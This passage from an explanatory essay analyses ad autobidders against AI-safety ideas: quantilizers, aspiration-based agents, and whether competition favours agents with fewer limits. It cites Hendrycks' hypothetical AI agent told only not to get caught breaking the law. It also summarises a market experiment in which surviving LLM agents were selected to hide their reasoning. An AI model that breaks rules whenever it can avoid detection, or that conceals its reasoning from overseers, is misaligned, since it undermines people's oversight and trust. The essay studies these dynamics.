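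For the pizzeria, the base distribution could be the bids that experienced managers have set for similar campaigns. A 0.1-quantilizer would rank these bids by predicted orders and choose at random from the top tenth. Suppose one bid in 100 attracts fake orders that cost the pizzeria $1,000, and the ranking does not account for this. Copying a randomly chosen manager's bid has an expected cost of $10. If the bad bid is in the top tenth, the quantilizer picks it one time in ten, for an expected cost of $100. If it ranks first, a maximiser picks it every time and loses $1,000. Taylor proved that, in general, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

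A quantilizer can also avoid Armstrong's problem. If managers almost never hand their campaigns to an unrestrained maximiser, the quantilizer will seldom do so either.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions in a row, as a bidder does. Two successive choices from the top tenth can make a particular pair of bids 100 times as likely as it was among the managers. A bidder that updates every ten minutes makes 144 choices a day. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* therefore extends the idea from single actions to policies, rules for a whole series of decisions.

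It is also unclear whether ad bidding needs this protection. *When to use quantilization* argues that if the hidden losses have a known limit, an agent may as well choose the action that scores best. A daily budget caps most of what the pizzeria can lose. Bidders trained to mark down unfamiliar bids still choose the bid with the highest estimate, so they lack a quantilizer's guarantee.

Aspiration-based agents have goals that don't involve maximisation. The SatisfIA project, which set out its aims in *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction* (2024), gives an agent a value or range to achieve. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* uses the example of a household robot that buys apples for a family that eats 21 a week and likes to keep five in reserve. If eight are left, the robot should buy 18. A satisficer asked for at least 18 apples, by contrast, "would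 thus still be happy to maximize" and could buy 500.

The agent works out the smallest and largest totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then picks one action that would leave it at or below its aspiration and another that would leave it at or above, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the aspiration. Suppose it needs 2.5 apples on average. Staying at home brings none, and walking to the market brings at least three. It walks to the market with probability five sixths and aims for three apples there; otherwise it stays at home. This procedure always gives the right expected total if the agent's model of the world is accurate and the aspiration is achievable.

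*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Many plans usually meet such a goal, so the agent can choose a cautious one. The pizzeria could ask such a bidder for 140 to 160 orders at an average cost of no more than $10 each. The bidder would have no reason to buy a 161st order, even if it cost $4.

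Dima and colleagues also count Decision Transformers as non-maximising, because these models aim for a particular total reward. Ad platforms set that total high, so such a bidder can behave like a maximiser, even though its design would also let it aim for a modest one.

### The pizzeria's bidder under the test

The table applies the three definitions to the four-tier example. The satisficer needs 100 orders and tries low bids first.

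| Target and budget | Satisficer | Constrained maximiser | Set-point follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 target, $5,000 budget | 100 orders for $400 | 210 for $2,100 | 210 for $2,100 |
| $10 target, $600 budget | 100 for $400 | 120 for $600 | 60 for $600 |
| $5 target, $2,100 budget | 100 for $400 | 120 for $600 | 120 for $600 |
| $20 target, $6,000 budget | 100 for $400 | 310 for $5,100 | About 241 for $4,825 |

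Researchers describe a bidder with a $10 target and a $5,000 budget. When its early orders cost less than the target, it bids higher and spends the savings on more expensive orders, so it is not a satisficer.

With a $600 budget and a target of $10 per order, Google's bidder used to behave roughly like a constrained maximiser. Since August 2026 it has behaved more like a set-point follower. It gives up 60 orders to raise its average cost per order from $5 to $10, which a maximiser with a $10 ceiling would not do. The same target can still act as a ceiling in app campaigns, which Google left on the old system.

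However, the new bidder still seeks volume. Google's software tries to spend the budget, which buys 60 orders at an average of $10. An agent that only had to meet the average could buy a single order for $10 and stop.

With a $5 target and a $2,100 budget, the bidder buys 120 orders and leaves $1,500 unspent. If the pizzeria raises the target to $6, the bidder buys 30 more orders for another $300. A satisficer for which 120 orders were enough would not buy more when the target rose. Google likewise tells advertisers that setting a more efficient target will probably affect their daily spend.

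The last row is the most revealing, although nobody appears to have tested this case on a real platform. All 310 available orders cost $16.45 on average, which is below the $20 target. A constrained maximiser would buy them all. A strict set-point follower would refuse about 69 of the $4 orders to raise its average to $20. Nothing suggests that Google's campaigns with ample budgets turn away cheap orders in this way.

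### An ad contract that stops at enough

In a guaranteed-delivery contract, a publisher promises an advertiser a fixed number of impressions over a set period at an agreed price. Suppose the pizzeria pays a local news site $5,000 for a million impressions in June. If the site delivers the millionth on June 28, it can take the ad down, and delivering another 50,000 would earn the site nothing more.

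This resembles the service-level agreements described in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which usually state the minimum performance a customer will accept rather than the best the provider could manage. The same paper notes that one agent can have both satisficing and optimising goals. The news site satisfices in its contract with the pizzeria, but probably to make as much money as it can from its remaining space. It also has a reason to fill the contract with the least valuable impressions the terms allow.

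Adding a minimum to an autobidder would not make it stop buying once it reached that minimum. Aggarwal and colleagues mention that an advertiser's constraints can include a guaranteed number of wins. If the pizzeria's bidder had to win at least 100 orders and then as many more as possible, it would still buy 210. To make it stop at 100, the pizzeria would have to replace the instruction to maximise or set a maximum number of orders.

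### Whether the label matters

*Informal introduction* reserves the word "maximiser" for an agent whose decision procedure takes an objective and runs an optimisation algorithm on it. It concedes that every agent would be a maximiser if it were enough to find, after the fact, something that the agent's behaviour maximises. A bidder that stops at 100 orders, for example, maximises a score that is highest at 100. By that looser standard, the labels could be just different ways of describing the same software. Most of the autobidders described earlier meet the stricter standard, since they estimate the multiplier that brings the most value within the limits.

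An outsider can't inspect Google's code to see whether it qualifies, and may not need to. Artinger and colleagues contrast Simon, who wanted to know how people actually decide, with the economist Milton Friedman, who judged a theory by whether its predictions were accurate enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly treats goals in software as a useful way to describe and predict what an AI agent does. On this view, a label is worth using if it helps predict what will happen when a limit changes, and the rows of the table differ enough to check this.

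A further test could show whether "set-point follower" is the right name for Google's new bidder. Suppose the pizzeria has a $20 target and a budget of $2,040, which is two fifths of the cost of all the available orders. A constrained maximiser would buy 207 orders at an average of $9.86. A set-point follower would buy 102 at $20. But if Google's software bids as though the budget were unlimited and skips auctions at random, it would enter two fifths of them and get 124 orders at $16.45. Its average would then rise towards the target after August without the software aiming for that value. Google's public statements and the results that agencies have published fit both explanations.

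Some of the disagreement is only about words. The set-point follower in the table could equally be called a constrained maximiser whose average cost must equal the target, and under either description it would get 60 orders for $600. It would be wrong to call it a maximiser with a $10 ceiling, because such a bidder would get 120 orders.

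## Whether competition drives out bidders with limits

A bidder with limits passes up auctions that an unlimited rival could win. Some writers on AI argue that competition will generally favour agents with fewer limits. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent merely not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule may rarely break the law, but it has an advantage whenever breaking it would help.

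Gwern makes a similar argument about autonomy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives advice, such as a driving route, while an agent AI acts on its own. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool, and it should do better whenever acting helps.

Applied to advertising, the argument has four steps:

1. A bidder without limits wins more than a bidder with limits.
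2. Winning brings it more resources.
3. Its design spreads, either because it has more resources or because losers copy it.
4. Bidders with limits disappear.

Hendrycks bases the spreading step on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three, partly because companies with less capable designs will copy better ones.

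### More orders, less money

The pizzeria's results support the first step. The table uses the four-tier example and assumes each order is worth $12 before advertising costs.

| Bidder | Orders | Spend | Daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 310 | $5,100 | −$1,380 |
| $10 target | 210 | $2,100 | $420 |
| $6 target | 150 | $900 | $900 |

The bidder with no limits wins the most orders but loses the most money. Gwern's reasoning guarantees only that an agent with more options can do at least as well by its own measure. This bidder's measure is the number of orders, so it buys 100 of them at $30 each. If it maximised profit instead, it would make the same $900 as the bidder with the $6 target, without needing any limits. The target is useful because the usual autobidder's goal doesn't take money into account.

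Limits can also be too tight. If an order is worth $35, a bidder with no limit makes $5,750 a day, while one with a $10 target makes $5,250 and one with a $6 target makes $4,350. Competition between pizzerias would then favour the one that removed its limits.

A business that loses money on ads can outlast a careful rival if it has enough cash. Suppose two pizzerias, North and South, each have $20,000 in savings and fixed costs of $500 a day, and an order is again worth $12. North removes its limits, while South bids $12 per order. North wins every order, but South's bids raise the price of the 150 cheapest orders to $12, so North pays $6,000 a day for orders worth $3,720. After fixed costs, North loses $2,780 a day and runs out of money in just over a week. South gets no orders from ads, loses $500 a day, and can last 40 days.

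If North had $200,000 from investors, South would close first. North would then pay $5,100 a day for ads again, but it would still lose $1,880 a day after fixed costs and would eventually have to set a limit to survive. The bidding software has no savings or costs of its own, so in both cases the pizzerias' finances determine which one closes.

### Who keeps the winnings

When an autobidder wins an auction, the advertiser gets any sale that follows and the platform gets the payment. The autobidder keeps nothing, and the advertiser sets its next budget, however many auctions it has won. Hendrycks worries about agents that use the resources and influence they gain to keep people relying on them. An ordinary ad bidder can't do this, because it controls only its bids.

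A successful bidder can still get more money if the advertiser decides to raise its budget. An advertiser that checks its profits should give less money to a bidder that pays $30 each for orders worth $12, but an advertiser that looks only at the number of orders might give it more.

### How a bidding design spreads

Because the platform usually runs the bidders, it can replace a design without any advertiser going out of business. Within 11 days in August 2026, Google changed how budget-limited campaigns bid, whether the advertiser's business was thriving or struggling. Google described this as a change to bidding only and left the auction rules alone. It replaced the old bidder even though that bidder had been getting more conversions for the same budget.

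Selection among automated bidders resembles dog breeding more than natural selection in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often selected for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attacked people were less likely to reproduce. Competition among dogs to be chosen therefore produced gentler dogs. Boudry and Friederich argue that a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI systems if people control which ones get copied. They also warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders want aggressive dogs.

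Autobidders don't copy themselves, so whether bidders with limits survive depends on what platforms select for. Platforms have mixed incentives. Looser limits often bring in more revenue, which may be one reason so many platforms start new campaigns without a cost target. But Baidu's paper *AiAds* notes that advertisers move their budgets to whichever platform gives them the best return. A platform whose bidders ignored cost would lose business to its competitors.

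Selection also happens before a bidder reaches the market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes training as the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems, and adds that developers and users may also discard systems that perform badly after release. Both kinds of selection can favour bidders that keep to their limits. AuctionNet's scoring rule penalises missed cost targets, and Kuaishou adopted HOBA after it kept to cost targets better than the old system in a live test.

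Biologists and philosophers disagree about how long people will keep this kind of control over AI in general. In a 2026 paper summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous form of evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm.

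Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. Today's ad bidders are easy to classify because platforms decide which versions run. Software that earned its own money and paid for its own copies would be harder to classify.

### A market in which the agents go bankrupt

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small market in which selection does act on the agents themselves. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each round, every agent answered the same question, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

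Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and had the model rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors for a replacement agent. The agents received neither the payment rule nor any feedback.

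At first, a typical agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. The table shows how the agents changed, averaged over ten runs of each market.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
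| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts required agents to work silently and show no reasoning. Competition spread this strict limit because it saved money, so selection does not always favour agents with fewer restrictions.

The result is less reassuring about selection's other effects. Agents were not paid to get answers wrong, but their accuracy collapsed because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. Similarly, a platform that kept whichever bidders had the lowest cost per reported conversion might end up with bidders that mostly reach regular customers, who would have ordered anyway.

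The rise in accuracy under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the prompts may improve them even without selection. The agents also never traded or bid against each other. The experiment shows a possible effect of selection but not how common it is, because Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task and adjusted some settings in a pilot.

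### Bidding to appear above a rival

Google's target outranking share bidding strategy let an advertiser name a competitor and aim to appear above it in a chosen share of auctions. If two advertisers each want to appear above the other in 80% of auctions, at least one must miss its target, and both have a reason to keep raising their bids.

Suppose two advertisers compete for the same clicks, and South will bid up to $3 a click and North up to $5. North wins and pays about $3. If 5% of clicks lead to an order worth $12, a click is worth 60 cents on average, and North pays $600 for 200 clicks that bring in $120. If South then raises its maximum to $6, South wins and pays about $5. The contest ends when one of them reaches its bid cap, runs out of budget or gives up. If North had a target of $10 per order, it could pay $3 a click, or $60 per order, only while cheaper orders elsewhere kept its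 average cost per order within the target.

Google stopped offering the strategy for new campaigns in late June 2019. Search Engine Land's *Google sunsetting two bidding strategies in June* reported that existing campaigns would move to another strategy later that year, but Shah (2020), in *Update on the move to Impression Share bid strategy*, announced the following June that they would switch over the next few weeks. In *Simplifying portfolio bid strategies*, Shah described the withdrawal as part of an effort to "streamline and simplify" the bidding options. Bidding wars may have become a problem, but this explanation is not evidence that they had.

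The replacement, target impression share, aims to show an ad in a chosen percentage of the auctions it could enter. Search Engine Land's *Google releases Target Impression Share, its latest Smart Bidding strategy* explains that advertisers can ask for the very top of the page, anywhere above the unpaid results, or anywhere on the page. They can set the percentage as high as 100%.

A target for how often an ad appears does not always lead to a bidding war. If a page has room for four ads, four pizzerias can all appear on it every time. But only one can have the top place, so if two of them ask for it 100% of the time, they will bid against each other. The main things that stop the price from rising are then their budgets and any bid limits they set. Google warns against setting a bid limit too low because the software may then miss its goal.

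Google's *About Target impression share bidding* gives the example of a local shoe store competing with larger stores for important searches nearby. The larger stores can probably afford to keep bidding for longer, so the local store should set its limit at what a click is worth to it, even if it misses some searches. Google also suggests target impression share bidding for searches on an advertiser's own brand, but in eBay's experiment, brand ads brought few extra visits. It is unclear how often impression share goals raise click prices.

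### What has happened to advertisers with tight limits

Advertisers have largely given up one kind of limit, setting each bid by hand. Gwern argues that if a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. In a search auction, nobody has time to approve each bid. Competition was probably part of the reason for the change, but so was Google's decision to reserve some information for its own software.

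Limits on cost have lasted much better. Li and Tang wrote in 2022 that autobidders with a return or cost target dominated the market in many regions. They gave no figures, but their statement is hard to reconcile with the prediction that bidders with limits will disappear.

In Baidu's data, bidders with a cost target also strengthened their position. *AiAds* describes a group of 13,350 advertisers, of whom 670 used its automated system with a target CPA. The table shows how their results changed between the last week of 2017 and the last week of 2018.

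| Measure | With the automated system | Other advertisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | +30.2% | +8.8% |
| Spending | +27.2% | +10.9% |
| Conversions | +22.7% | +5.2% |
| Cost per conversion | +3.7% | +5.4% |

The advertisers with a cost target got more conversions and raised their budgets more than the other advertisers did. However, Baidu chose which advertisers would use the system and needed their permission, so those advertisers may already have been growing faster. The system also changed other things besides their bids. The other advertisers presumably had limits too, in the form of manual bids, and Baidu didn't report any advertiser's profits.

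In a separate A/B test, the system increased conversions by more than 56%, a much larger gain than in the year-long comparison. Baidu expected the advantage to shrink as more advertisers adopted the system, since they compete in the same auctions. This effect could explain some of the difference between the two results, as could the different methods used to measure them.

eBay's experiment is still the best evidence on profit. A tighter limit on its search ads would have made eBay more money, at least in the short run, though this may not hold for a little-known business.

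Rivals' responses are harder to observe. Rijo describes advertisers unaffected by Google's August change who raised their ROAS targets after it, tightening their limits rather than loosening them to compete. But this is one company's account of a few unusual weeks, and many of those advertisers may have misunderstood the change.

Click prices also don't show whether competition drives out bidders with limits, because Google's changes to its bidding software and auctions can raise prices even when no advertiser loosens a limit.

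None of this evidence shows whether businesses with tight advertising limits are more likely to lose market share or close. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar businesses with different targets for several years and record their profits as well as their ad spending. A platform could start by recommending tighter targets to new advertisers in randomly chosen cities, then comparing their survival rate after two years with that of new advertisers in other cities. If it randomised within a city instead, a pizzeria that tightened its target would make clicks cheaper for the pizzerias it was being compared with.
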